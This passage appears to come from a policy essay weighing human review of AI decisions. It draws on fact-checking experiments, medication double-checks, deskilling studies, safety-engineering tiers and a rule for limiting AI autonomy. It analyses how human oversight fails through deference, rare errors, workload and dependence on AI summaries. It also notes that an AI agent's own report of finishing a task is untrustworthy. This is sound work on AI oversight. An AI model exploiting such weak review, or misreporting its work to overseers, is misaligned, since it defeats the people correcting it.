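On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the workers' majority vote was more accurate than the AI's verdicts (71.3% to 60.5%). When Jain and colleagues used the workers' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. An agency that looked only at the overall averages would drop the workers and lose that gain.

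Unassisted review was worth keeping only for the 280 sentences, about one in seven of the total, on which people got about 30 more right than the AI did. On the rest, the published averages imply that the AI was right about 92% of the time and the people's majority vote about 82%, so letting people decide those sentences too would have lost about 165 correct verdicts.

The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old, and people might outperform a newer model on fewer sentences.

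Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Ten separate groups rated them, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's output. Individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. Only one kind of help led to a statistically significant improvement. Raters who saw the AI's search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time.

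This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong. Showing raters two AI arguments, one for each side, did not help. Every kind of assistance made raters slower.

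In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. These raters had help from the AI, which had chosen the evidence they read. The result suggests that an agency could keep the human reviewer and withhold only the AI's conclusions where unassisted review is weak.

### How practice changed the result

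The AI's evidence may not account for the whole rise in accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues had let earlier participants join the follow-up, and raters were improving with practice. In a later round, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Using their majority vote for those sentences gave an overall accuracy of 90.3%, and adding the AI's evidence gave 90.5%, so the evidence now made almost no difference.

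Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made practiced raters less accurate. They were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, four percentage points fewer than practiced raters who worked alone. The same output made no significant difference to the average accuracy of less practiced raters.

It is uncertain how much practice improved accuracy. Individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences rose by 7.6 points, but the paper gives two figures for the accuracy of the first round's majority vote, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. The later majority vote was 85.8% accurate. If the appendix is right, majority votes hardly improved, and letting people decide all the sentences would have lost about 90 correct verdicts instead of 165.

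An agency that tested its reviewers only once could keep the wrong arrangement for years. It might drop unassisted review because beginners did badly, or keep it after a better AI had begun to outperform the reviewers on every kind of case.

### No cases where people add anything

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still improve decisions if the agency can tell in advance which cases the reviewer handles better, or can correctly settle disagreements between the two. The AI's confidence made the first possible in the fact-checking experiments. If the agency can do neither, the review adds only expense and false reversals.

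Human input is apparently no longer worth keeping in chess, where computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of a person and a computer by 2017, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The article describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA that expects the same in parts of medicine. The essay cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, in which adding a person improved results where people had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better.

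That analysis is a reason not to put a person in charge of a better AI by default. But it describes averages across tasks, and in the fact-checking experiments, using people on only some cases beat the AI's average. Most of the essay's medical evidence comes from simulated patients, and a few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, including on cases with unusual features. Two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI.

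Theoretical physics offers a more direct test of expert checking. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and no hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3.

At first the researchers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists had corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case. An organization that had treated the specialists' original answers as final would have overturned several correct results to catch one mistake.

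Some of these experts had used AI on their solutions, so they had not worked unassisted. The researchers may also have missed errors that Astra and the experts shared, because matching answers gave them no reason to check again. The experts' solutions were useful even when they were wrong. Without them, nobody could have measured how good the model was, and disagreements with the model helped the experts find their own mistakes.

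In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists auditing several sets of test questions checked whether the question and its official solution were sound before asking whether the model or the automatic grader had made a mistake. An agency could settle disagreements between officials and an AI the same way, by checking the instructions and the official's reasoning before blaming the AI.

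A day of unassisted checking by an expert is now hard to justify as a routine safeguard for calculations like these. Chandra and colleagues still want people to choose the problems, because they say current agents dwell on details physicists consider uninteresting and rarely switch to a better problem when the first proves too hard. They present this as their own experience, not a measurement.

### Errors too rare to hold attention

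As an AI improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and may get worse at spotting those that remain. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported testing this effect at a breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the radiologists' ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

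Reading a claim file is different from searching an image, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the experiment shows that a test set full of errors can overstate how many errors reviewers catch in daily work. A hospital that relied on the special session would have expected its radiologists to catch 88% of these cancers, but in daily work they caught 70%.

When the AI rarely errs, false reversals also outnumber corrections. If the AI in the earlier break-even example got only one decision in 1,000 wrong, an unassisted official with the same catch rate (60%) and false reversal rate (4%) would correct six of 10,000 decisions and wrongly overturn about 400. Nearly all of the official's objections would be mistaken, so whoever handles them may stop reading them carefully.

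### Too many cases to review

An official with seven hours a day for reviews can check 30 claims at 14 minutes each, or 105 at four minutes each. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong, and a careful review catches 60% of errors but a hurried one only 10%. Over 100 days, the official would find 36 errors with careful reviews and 21 with hurried ones. Hurried reviews would find more only if they caught more than about 17% of errors, which is possible if many errors are obvious.

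Reviews can also turn into habit. *Independent Double Checks*, advice from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, describes how checks of medicines fail when people barely assess what they are checking or stop looking once the first details seem right.

High volume may not be the only cause of weak review. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff took part in a simulation with planted errors and hazards. They performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check, and fewer than half completed even the most common step, checking the dose. Cutting the number of reviews gives people time to check properly, but they also need to know what a proper check involves.

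### Lost skill

Reviewers who normally work with AI may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors at four Polish centers had started using an AI that helps find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to The Decoder, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before the AI became routine and some after.

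Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that it was partly caused by relying too much on AI.

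This was an observational study of a single AI system, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. Raters in the fact-checking experiments showed no sign of the same loss. Their unassisted accuracy rose between rounds, even though they had AI help on many of the tasks in between. But they were still learning, while the Polish doctors had an established skill to lose. If the VA measured its officials' unassisted catch rate and then gave them an AI for 95% of claims, the old figure might be too high for the other 5%, so the VA would need to measure it again.

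### No time or power to act

A good reviewer is of little use if the decision takes effect before they finish or if nobody listens to their objection. The obstacle can be social as well as legal. ISMP lists deference to authority as a common reason checks fail, because people feel unable to question a colleague or let themselves be talked out of a doubt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior nurse's preparation. An official might be just as reluctant to question a system that the agency's head has publicly praised.

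Tracking officials' objections, rather than their reviews, can reveal whether the review has any power. If officials object to 50 decisions in a year and none of the decisions changes, either every objection was mistaken or the review has no power. Someone outside the office should be able to tell which by examining a few of the objections.

### The record of double-checking medicines

For decades, hospitals have used a similar safeguard by having a second nurse check the drug, dose and patient before the first nurse gives certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works these out from the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. Asking a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds five units of insulin is a primed check, because it reveals the expected answer, much as an AI's verdict does in assisted review.

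Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, traces double-checking medication to the United States in the 1960s, where hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering without testing whether it reduced errors in a clinic. Westbrook and colleagues later observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital in Sydney. Hospital policy required an independent check for nearly 70% of the doses. Of the doses that required one, only 1% received an independent check, and 93% received a primed check.

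Where hospital policy required a double check, observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. Errors included any departure from hospital policy. Nurses rarely skipped a required check altogether, so the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. It also shows almost nothing about independent checks, because nurses hardly ever did them.

The results were better where checking was optional. When nurses chose to ask for a check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they didn't, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nearly all these checks were primed too. Perhaps nurses asked for help when they had a doubt and so paid attention to the answer. Nurses who asked for a check were also less likely to be multitasking, which could explain part of the difference.

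To test whether independence itself helps, Westbrook and colleagues planted errors in a randomized trial with 82 nurses. Nurses working alone detected 66% of the errors, and independent pairs detected 78%. If both members of a pair had worked as well as a nurse alone and missed errors independently, the pair would have detected about 89%. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, and some nurses made less effort when a colleague would also check, which psychologists call social loafing.

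The benefit was limited to experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose from 63% to 83%. Nurses with less than five years' experience did no better in pairs. Westbrook concludes that hospitals should end mandatory double-checking and let nurses decide when they need a second opinion. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, since independent checks did work for experienced nurses. But the nurses overwhelmingly said such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

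Earlier research doesn't settle the dispute. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) found 13 studies, three of them good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. No study measured harm to patients. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should still use the checks selectively.

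*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a children's hospital in Michigan whose intensive care unit returned to single checks for most medicines. The hospital had completed at least four projects in five years to make nurses follow the double-checking rule, with no appreciable change in errors. Nurses in the unit needed 7.5 minutes on average just to find a colleague, and the computer stayed locked until the colleague signed. The return to single checks saved about five hours of nursing time a day.

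In the first year, the rate of errors with those medicines fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. However, Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) report in *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit* that the difference was not statistically significant over 40 months. They also found no significant change in deaths or length of stay. The unit counted errors that staff reported, and the much higher count by observers in Sydney suggests that staff may never notice many errors. Ending the checks therefore caused no obvious disaster, but the study could have missed a modest rise in unnoticed errors. The hospital kept the checks for chemotherapy and intravenous nutrition.

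### Abolish, repair or replace

To find out whether a review is worth keeping, an agency can start with the decisions it changed. The review's direct effect comes entirely from those decisions, so nobody has to search for the errors it missed. Compared with having no review,

value = (right reversals × L) − (wrong reversals × l) − cost of all reviews

where L is again the harm from a wrong decision that stands and l the harm from a false reversal. Suppose 1,000 reviews cost $100 each and overturn 30 decisions. A panel with more time and better evidence finds that six of the reversals were right and 24 were wrong. If a false reversal costs $1,000, the review pays only when L is above about $20,700. If the panel finds no right reversals in several thousand reviews, the agency needs a strong reason to continue.

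This count leaves out how a review affects the people who make the first decision, who may take more or less care because someone will check their work. In the trial by Westbrook and colleagues, early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers. An agency may likewise accept a less accurate AI because it believes officials will catch the mistakes. Abolishing a review that catches few mistakes would remove this false reassurance.

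A trial can capture these effects. The agency stops the review for a randomly chosen half of its offices or cases, then has a panel check both halves for errors. If 2% of final decisions are normally wrong and the agency wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point, it needs about 2,400 cases in each half, at the usual 5% one-sided significance level and 80% power. It needs more if it assigns whole offices, because cases from the same office tend to be alike. The trial should leave out decisions where a single missed error would be catastrophic, as the Michigan hospital left out chemotherapy.

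Abolition is only one remedy, and what else might work depends on why the review fails.

| Why the review fails | What might repair it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| People add nothing on any kind of case | Probably nothing | A second AI with different weaknesses |
| Errors are too rare to hold attention | Planted errors, or a set of cases where errors are more common | A fixed program that checks every case |
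| There are too many cases | Fewer reviews, with enough time for each | Automatic checks of routine details |
| Reviewers have lost their skill | Practice with known answers | Reviewers who still do the work without AI |
| Reviewers lack time or power | A delay before the decision takes effect, and the right to stop it | Limits on the AI, set in advance |

Fixing a weak review has to involve changing the conditions people work in. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Reminders and training improved compliance in some studies, but a timely signature doesn't show that anyone checked independently.

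Precise instructions can make a large difference. ISMP describes a simulation in which nurses detected 15% of the cases where a medicine was about to go to the wrong patient when they used an ordinary checklist, and 80% when the checklist told them to verify particular identity details. Bonuses helped less in the fact-checking experiments, where Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among unassisted raters, the bonus didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the 280 sentences, though it raised accuracy from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong. It also didn't stop raters who saw the AI's verdict from relying on it too much.

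Replacing unassisted review makes sense when another check can find the same errors more reliably. ISMP prefers barcode scanning to a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient. Scanning avoids errors caused by boredom or similar labels. Two nurses may both misread a badly designed label, so even an independent human check is weak against errors whose cause affects both people. But ISMP prefers a second nurse for catching mistakes in programming an infusion pump.

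The agency also has to ask which errors no check covers. ISMP gives the example of a cancer ward where several people and a computer recalculate a patient's body surface area, but nobody confirms that the chemotherapy is due on that day of the treatment plan. Using one of those checks to verify the treatment plan instead would do more good than improving the recalculation. A benefits office might similarly find that three officials verify a veteran's dates of service and none looks for missing medical records.

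### Keeping a weak review for practice

One argument for keeping even a weak review is that people who never judge cases alone will forget how. The colonoscopy study gives this worry some support, and experts responding to it called for regular practice without AI, according to The Decoder. The agency may need the skill to handle cases when the AI fails, to grade a new AI, or to hear cases where the law requires a person.

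Weak unassisted review of live cases is a poor way for officials to practice. If errors are rare, officials seldom see one, and nobody tells them about those they missed. Their false reversals also harm real applicants. An agency could instead give officials closed cases whose correct answers it has since established, choose many that were wrongly decided, and tell officials afterwards which errors they missed. Their decisions in the exercise would not affect anyone.

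Physicists face the same choice. Chandra and colleagues write that calculations like theirs are no longer suitable first projects for young researchers, unless everyone understands that the purpose is to work through the problem rather than to get the result. Such calculations are now worth doing only as training.

Officials might take exercises less seriously than real claims. The agency can reduce this problem by mixing unmarked closed cases into the ordinary pile, provided officials can't recognize them. It should also decide how much skill it needs. A benefits office whose AI fails for a week can usually let new claims wait, so it may need only a few people who can work without AI, plus enough to grade the next system. An emergency ward can't make patients wait, so most of its doctors need to be able to work without AI.

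Some skills are hard to maintain by practicing on closed cases. A doctor can study recordings of old colonoscopies, but a live procedure requires handling the instrument while searching for adenomas, and simulators may not reproduce that well enough. If practice requires live procedures without AI, some patients will face a higher risk of a missed adenoma so that the doctor stays skilled for others. A hospital could reduce that risk by having a second doctor watch the AI's output and speak up before the procedure ends if the first has missed something.

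## What can risk tiers from safety engineering contribute?

A hospital adds a layer of protection for the patient when it has a second doctor watch the AI's output during a colonoscopy. Engineers who design chemical plants, nuclear facilities and cars have long had to decide how many such layers a hazard needs. Many sort hazards into tiers and set a minimum level of protection for each. An agency could sort its decisions by risk in the same way and set a minimum level of checking for each tier.

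The break-even formula justifies almost any review when the possible loss is very large. Tiers could help in such cases by starting from how often the organization is willing to let the harm happen, instead of weighing costs against losses.

### How engineers set a tier

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety system. They compare that with the frequency the company can tolerate:

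required risk reduction = frequency without the system / tolerable frequency

Suppose a storage tank would overflow once in 20 years without an automatic shutoff, and the company will accept one overflow in 10,000 years. The shutoff has to reduce the risk 500-fold, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels.

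| Safety integrity level | Risk reduction | Chance that the system fails when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The shutoff would need level 2. If a hazard needs more than level 4 can provide, the company has to add other kinds of safeguard or change the plant.

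ISO 26262, a related standard for road vehicles, bases its levels on three ratings. Engineers rate how badly a fault could injure people (severity), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and how likely the driver or someone else is to avoid the harm (controllability). A potentially fatal fault that arises in everyday driving and that drivers can't reliably control gets level D, the strictest. Each one-step reduction in any rating lowers the level by one, from D through C, B and A to ordinary quality management.

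The controllability rating gives credit for human intervention before anyone has chosen the safeguards. An agency that copied this method could easily count its reviewers twice. If it puts benefit claims in a low tier because it expects an official to catch mistakes, it can't also count that official as one of the protections the tier requires.

Both standards determine how much protection a hazard needs but mostly do not specify what should provide it, so a high tier is not a reason to choose unassisted review over other protections.

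### Layers that have to fail independently

A plant usually has several safeguards against the same accident. Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how much protection they provide together. Frederickson's *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (2002) reproduces draft guidance on LOPA from IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries. Analysts start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails.

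In the guidance's example, a chemical reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years. Someone gets hurt in a fire only if five more things happen: the control system fails to shut off the steam, the operator doesn't respond to an alarm, the relief valve fails, something ignites the vapor, and a person is in the area. The analysts put the relief valve's chance of failure at one in 100 and each of the other four chances at one in ten. Multiplying these figures gives an estimate of one such accident in 10 million years.

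The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. The alarm counts as a separate layer because its sensor feeds a different controller from the one that regulates the steam. When a fault in the steam control starts the problem, the analysts stop counting that control as a layer, and the estimated accident frequency rises tenfold. Teaching slides from Purdue University likewise warn against counting equipment as a safeguard if it belongs to the control loop whose failure started the problem.

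Applied to AI, that rule would give no credit to a check by the same model that made the decision. This undervalues such checks, since models do catch some of their own mistakes. But it prevents an agency from multiplying the failure rates of the decision and the check as if they were independent.

Under the draft, a safeguard counts as a protection layer only if it reduces the risk at least tenfold and is available at least 90% of the time. It must also target one hazardous event, work independently of the other layers, be dependable, and allow regular testing. CCPS, a chemical engineers' center for process safety, lists independence first among its seven core attributes of a protection layer.

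Now suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year, 1% of them contain a harmful error, and assisted review misses half of those. Five harmful errors a year get through. If the agency will tolerate only one in ten years, it needs a further reduction of

(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5) / 0.1 = 50 times

An automatic shutoff would need only integrity level 1, the lowest, to achieve that. It would be hard for a person, who would have to catch 98% of the errors that got past the first review. The unassisted law students in the default judgment experiment caught 73% of serious defects, and nurses working alone caught 66% of planted medication errors. At 73%, a harmful error would still get through about every nine months.

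Applying the draft's rules strictly makes the agency's position worse. Assisted review only halves the number of errors, so it doesn't qualify as a protection layer, and the agency would need a hundredfold reduction from everything else.

### How much credit does a human check deserve?

Safety engineers often credit a human check with reducing risk tenfold, but that isn't a universal limit. The table of typical values that Frederickson reproduces assumes that an operator fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten, that a trained person who is not under stress fails once in 100 times, and that a person under stress fails at least half the time.

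Credit for a plant's basic control system, which includes the operator's routine actions, is limited to less than a tenfold reduction in risk, according to Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, a presentation from the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator. An operator's separate cross-check can count as a layer of its own if it meets the tests for independence. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (2010) notes that some companies give human layers no credit at all, partly because human error rates are so hard to estimate and measure.

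This choice determines whether the agency stays within its limit. With no credit for the unassisted reviewer, five harmful errors a year remain. With tenfold credit, there is one every two years, which is five times the limit. With hundredfold credit, there is one every 20 years, which is half the limit.

The hundredfold figure is hard to defend here. It describes trained people in general, and finding an omission in a long medical record is probably harder than most tasks plant operators train for. The experiments with law students and nurses suggest a three- or fourfold reduction. On that evidence, one unassisted reviewer can't reach the target.

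Adding reviewers may help less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Three people who each catch 73% of errors would achieve a 51-fold reduction if they missed errors independently. But according to the Purdue slides, engineers should not take credit for the operator more than once, and Chambers explains that even a single credit can be hard to justify because an operator often runs the process as well as guarding against its failures. The regulator would reject a claim of independence if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, triggered equipment that belonged to another layer, or had competing demands on their time.

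An assisted reviewer learns about the case from the AI's summary, much as an operator relies on the control system's sensor. An unassisted reviewer who must also clear a daily quota of claims would fail the test about competing demands.

Chambers adds that companies often take credit for detecting a hazard even though the operator must also work out what to do and do it. The same problem arises when an official spots a mistake but can't reopen the claim.

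Britain's fuel depots show that a regulator may want a mechanical safeguard besides more human checking. In 2005 a tank at the Buncefield depot overflowed and the vapor exploded. Chambers writes that before the accident, operators both controlled the filling of tanks and carried out the measures meant to reduce the risks of filling. Afterwards they kept both jobs, and an electromechanical device became the last layer of protection.

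An agency could combine layers in the same way. If unassisted review did reduce errors tenfold, and the agency could find and correct 80% of the remaining errors before they did harm, it would just meet its target. A fixed program that caught 80% of the remaining errors would work equally well, provided it didn't miss the same errors as the reviewer.

### When a second checker depends on the first

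Full credit or none is a crude choice for a checker who is partly independent. In 1983 a handbook for nuclear power plants, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), offered five levels in between and at the extremes. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one formula:

chance of a second failure after a first = a + (1 − a) × k

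Here k is the chance that the second checker fails when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence. For a second checker who would miss 10% of errors independently, the formula gives the following results. The last column applies them to the agency's five remaining errors a year.

| Dependence | a | Second checker misses | Harmful errors left per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.5 |
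| Low | 1/20 | 14.5% | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 22.9% | 1.1 |
| High | 1/2 | 55% | 2.8 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5 |

This is also the earlier formula for assisted review, applied only to errors that the assisting AI missed, with *a* as the reviewer's deference. A reviewer who defers half the time therefore has high dependence. That reviewer catches 45% of those errors instead of 90%, and so misses 55% instead of 10%, which gives a coincident-failure ratio of 5.5.

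The analysts in Anthropic's trial chose as if they had followed the agent 72% of the time. If it deferred that often, the same checker would miss about 75% of mistakes. The comparison is rough because neither option in that trial was a mistake.

The formula's shape makes sense, but Yang and Park found no documented basis for the values of a in the table. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for over four decades.

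Yang and Park have begun to produce better estimates of dependence, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated how often a student who got the first wrong also got the second wrong. The estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, all above the handbook's "moderate" level.

Those estimates are preliminary and may be too high. Each of the eight pairs had only 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in one or two of them. Since every pair had a joint failure, pairs without one may be missing from the data. The study also measured successive actions by one person, and a second person's errors may depend less on the first's. Until somebody measures dependence between reviewers and AI systems, the table is more useful for testing how much an agency's plan relies on independence than for predicting its errors.

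SPAR-H is a later method for estimating human error in nuclear plants. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that errors in separate tasks become dependent when people hold on to the same mistaken understanding of the situation. Separating the tasks in time or using a different crew may help, but neither guarantees independence, because people in one organization can share a wrong belief. New information breaks the dependence if it makes people reconsider.

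Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with a plant that was shut down when a relief valve opened and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. Analysts later had to estimate whether operators who missed the leak would also have failed to add coolant in time. Whaley and Kelly treat those two failures as independent because, as the level fell, the pumps would have started to malfunction and set off alarms, and the operators would have found it hard to keep believing that all was well.

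A benefits office can't count on an alarm to reveal a mistake. A second official who works from the same AI summary as the first gets no new information and may repeat the first official's mistake, even a month later in another building. An unassisted reviewer is more independent mainly because they read the original record, which may contradict the summary.

The type of review needed also depends on the type of error. Whaley and Kelly note that a slip by someone who understands the situation doesn't make the next error more likely, while a misunderstanding does. So an ordinary second look may be enough for mistyped dates, and an agency should save separate readings of the record for errors of interpretation.

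SPAR-H also assigns at least moderate dependence to the second checker in a series, and at least high dependence to the third or fourth. If each of three checkers would miss 10% of errors alone, and the first is fully independent, then at these minimum levels the first two together reduce errors 44-fold instead of the 100-fold expected from independent checkers. That is just short of the agency's target. Adding the third brings the reduction to about 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

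Whaley and Kelly would apply these minimums only to checkers who watch over the operator's shoulder and tend to trust the work because of their relationship with the operator. Reviewers who work separately could do better. Still, the calculation shows why an agency shouldn't multiply catch rates just because several people have signed.

### Independent checks in nuclear work

The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) turns these ideas into rules for people who set valves, connect circuits and calculate reactor settings. Its rationale is that any operator can make a mistake, but two are unlikely to make the same one independently. The faults shared among the 27 programmers' work in the 1986 experiment are a reason to be less confident of that.

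In the guide's normal method, the verifier stays away while the operator works, then comes later and goes through the procedure personally. This separation keeps the operator's actions from influencing the verifier, who would naturally assume that the valve was the right one after watching the operator read the instructions, check the label and turn it.

In some cases a later check is useless or comes too late. If the operator set a valve by closing it and counting turns, a verifier who repeated the procedure would undo the setting. If workers must tighten a cover's bolts in a certain order, inspecting the finished cover won't show whether they did. If a wrong connection could shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system, someone has to check the plan before anyone acts.

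For these cases the guide recommends concurrent dual verification. The operator and the verifier identify the component separately and agree on the action, and then the verifier watches the operator carry it out. This resembles human-first review, because both people commit to an answer before they compare. An agency could use concurrent verification for decisions that take effect at once and are hard to reverse, and separate later checks where it has time to repair a mistake.

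To decide what to verify, facilities first list the equipment that matters for nuclear safety, for health and the environment, or for the facility's mission. Then they choose the occasions when an error is most likely, such as when equipment returns to service after maintenance. An agency that followed this pattern would concentrate on the most serious decisions and on changes, such as a new benefit rule or a new version of the AI.

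Even on the listed equipment, the Department of Energy allows a supervisor to waive independent verification of a component on any of three grounds:

- The system would still do its job if the component were in the wrong position.
- An operator would know about the error immediately, from an alarm or another reliable indicator.
- The verifier would receive significant exposure to radiation or hazardous material, in which case the facility should find another way to check.

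The second ground could exempt many AI decisions from unassisted review, but the guide interprets it narrowly. Lights that show a valve's position are not enough, because sensors and displays fail, sometimes long before anyone notices. An AI agent's message that it has finished a task deserves no more trust than such a light.

Because a verifier can be wrong too, the guide also requires one who finds a discrepancy to leave the component alone and tell a supervisor, who settles the matter. An agency would do the same by letting an unassisted reviewer object to a decision but not overturn it.

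Before a reactor starts up, the department requires two independent results for one critical calculation, and a manager must reconcile any difference. If a computer program does the arithmetic, two people must still determine its inputs separately. The VA could similarly let software turn blood pressure readings into a rating but have two officials find the readings in the record without seeing each other's list. That protects against bad inputs, though a fault in the program would affect both results.

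Good checking also depends on people other than the verifier. The Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009, still current) covers the roles of leaders and the organization as well as individuals.

### A tiering rule for AI actions

Ghanem has written a rule of this kind, with five criteria, for AI systems that build, defend and test software. Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do, and reversibility is how easily and quickly someone could undo it. Time-criticality is high when the action can't wait for a competent person to review it. Verifiability is high when the action can be checked independently of the AI. Adversarial exposure is high when an attacker could influence the AI's inputs, or when the action affects the AI's own training data, settings or checks.

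The criteria determine the most that an AI may do.

| Limit on the AI | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Acts alone | Undoing the action is automatic and fast, consequence is low, verifiability is high, and adversarial exposure is low |
| Acts within limits that a person has set, while a supervisor can stop it | The action is too urgent for human review and is either reversible or verifiable, or it meets all but one of the conditions for acting alone |
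| Acts only after a person approves each action | Consequence is high or reversibility is low, and there is time for an informed review |
| Advises, and a person decides | Verifiability is low, and either consequence or adversarial exposure is high |
| Always a human decision | Changing the requirements or the AI's limits, accepting a remaining risk, retraining or replacing a model, disabling a safeguard, or signing off an incident |

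The rule classifies individual actions rather than whole systems. An AI that tests software for weaknesses may attack an isolated copy within preset limits, but it needs a person's approval for each live target. In a benefits agency, an AI might be allowed to put documents in date order by itself but only to advise on ratings.

A proposed disability rating shows how the rule works. The consequence is high, there is usually time for review, and no independent method can confirm how disabled someone is. The rating meets the conditions for both approval and advice. The stricter limit applies, so the AI may advise and an official decides. Changing the rating criteria is always a human decision, although Ghanem would let a machine draft the new wording.

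The rule has gaps in other cases. A letter confirming an appointment can't be recalled, but it does little harm, is easy to check and gives an attacker little to exploit. It meets all but one of the conditions for acting alone, so the AI could send it within preset limits. It also meets the conditions for requiring approval, because it is hard to reverse. The rule doesn't settle which treatment applies, and the choice matters a great deal to an agency that sends thousands of letters.

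An urgent action that is irreversible and highly harmful could also run without approval if an independent check existed. Elsewhere, Ghanem allows such actions to run automatically only if they are reversible and have limited consequences, so an agency should add that condition to the table.

The rule mainly limits what the AI may do and gives less guidance on what the person may see, which is its biggest gap for choosing between assisted and unassisted review. When a person has to approve an action, Ghanem wants them to form a judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation. When the AI only advises, the person may consider its output alongside other inputs from the start.

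An official would then have to judge a routine but irreversible step before reading the AI's view, but could read that view before judging a serious decision that nobody can verify. An unassisted opinion may matter more for the serious decision, so the agency could require officials to record their own judgment first in both cases.

Ghanem has a named person, independent of the team that builds or runs the AI, set the boundary between "low" and "high". That lets each organization fit the rule to its own work, but two agencies could put the same decision in different tiers. Ghanem proposes the rule but reports no trial of it, and it would still have to be adapted from software security to benefits or asylum decisions.

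### What doesn't carry over

Engineers can learn a relief valve's failure rate from repeated tests. In the reactor example, the plant had tested its valve every year for 15 years and never found it blocked. But an AI system may change several times a year, and each version can make different mistakes that the same reviewer may find easier or harder to spot.

Claims about reviewers can at least be tested. If a reviewer catches 29 planted errors without a miss, an agency can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such errors, which is enough to credit them with a tenfold reduction in errors. Crediting them with a fiftyfold reduction requires a 98% catch rate, and showing that with the same confidence takes 149 catches in a row. Repeating the smaller test for each new model is realistic, but the larger one would be a burden for most offices.

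Waiting to see whether real harm occurs is no substitute, because the agency would need about 30 years without any harm to be 95% confident that it was meeting a target of one harm in ten years.

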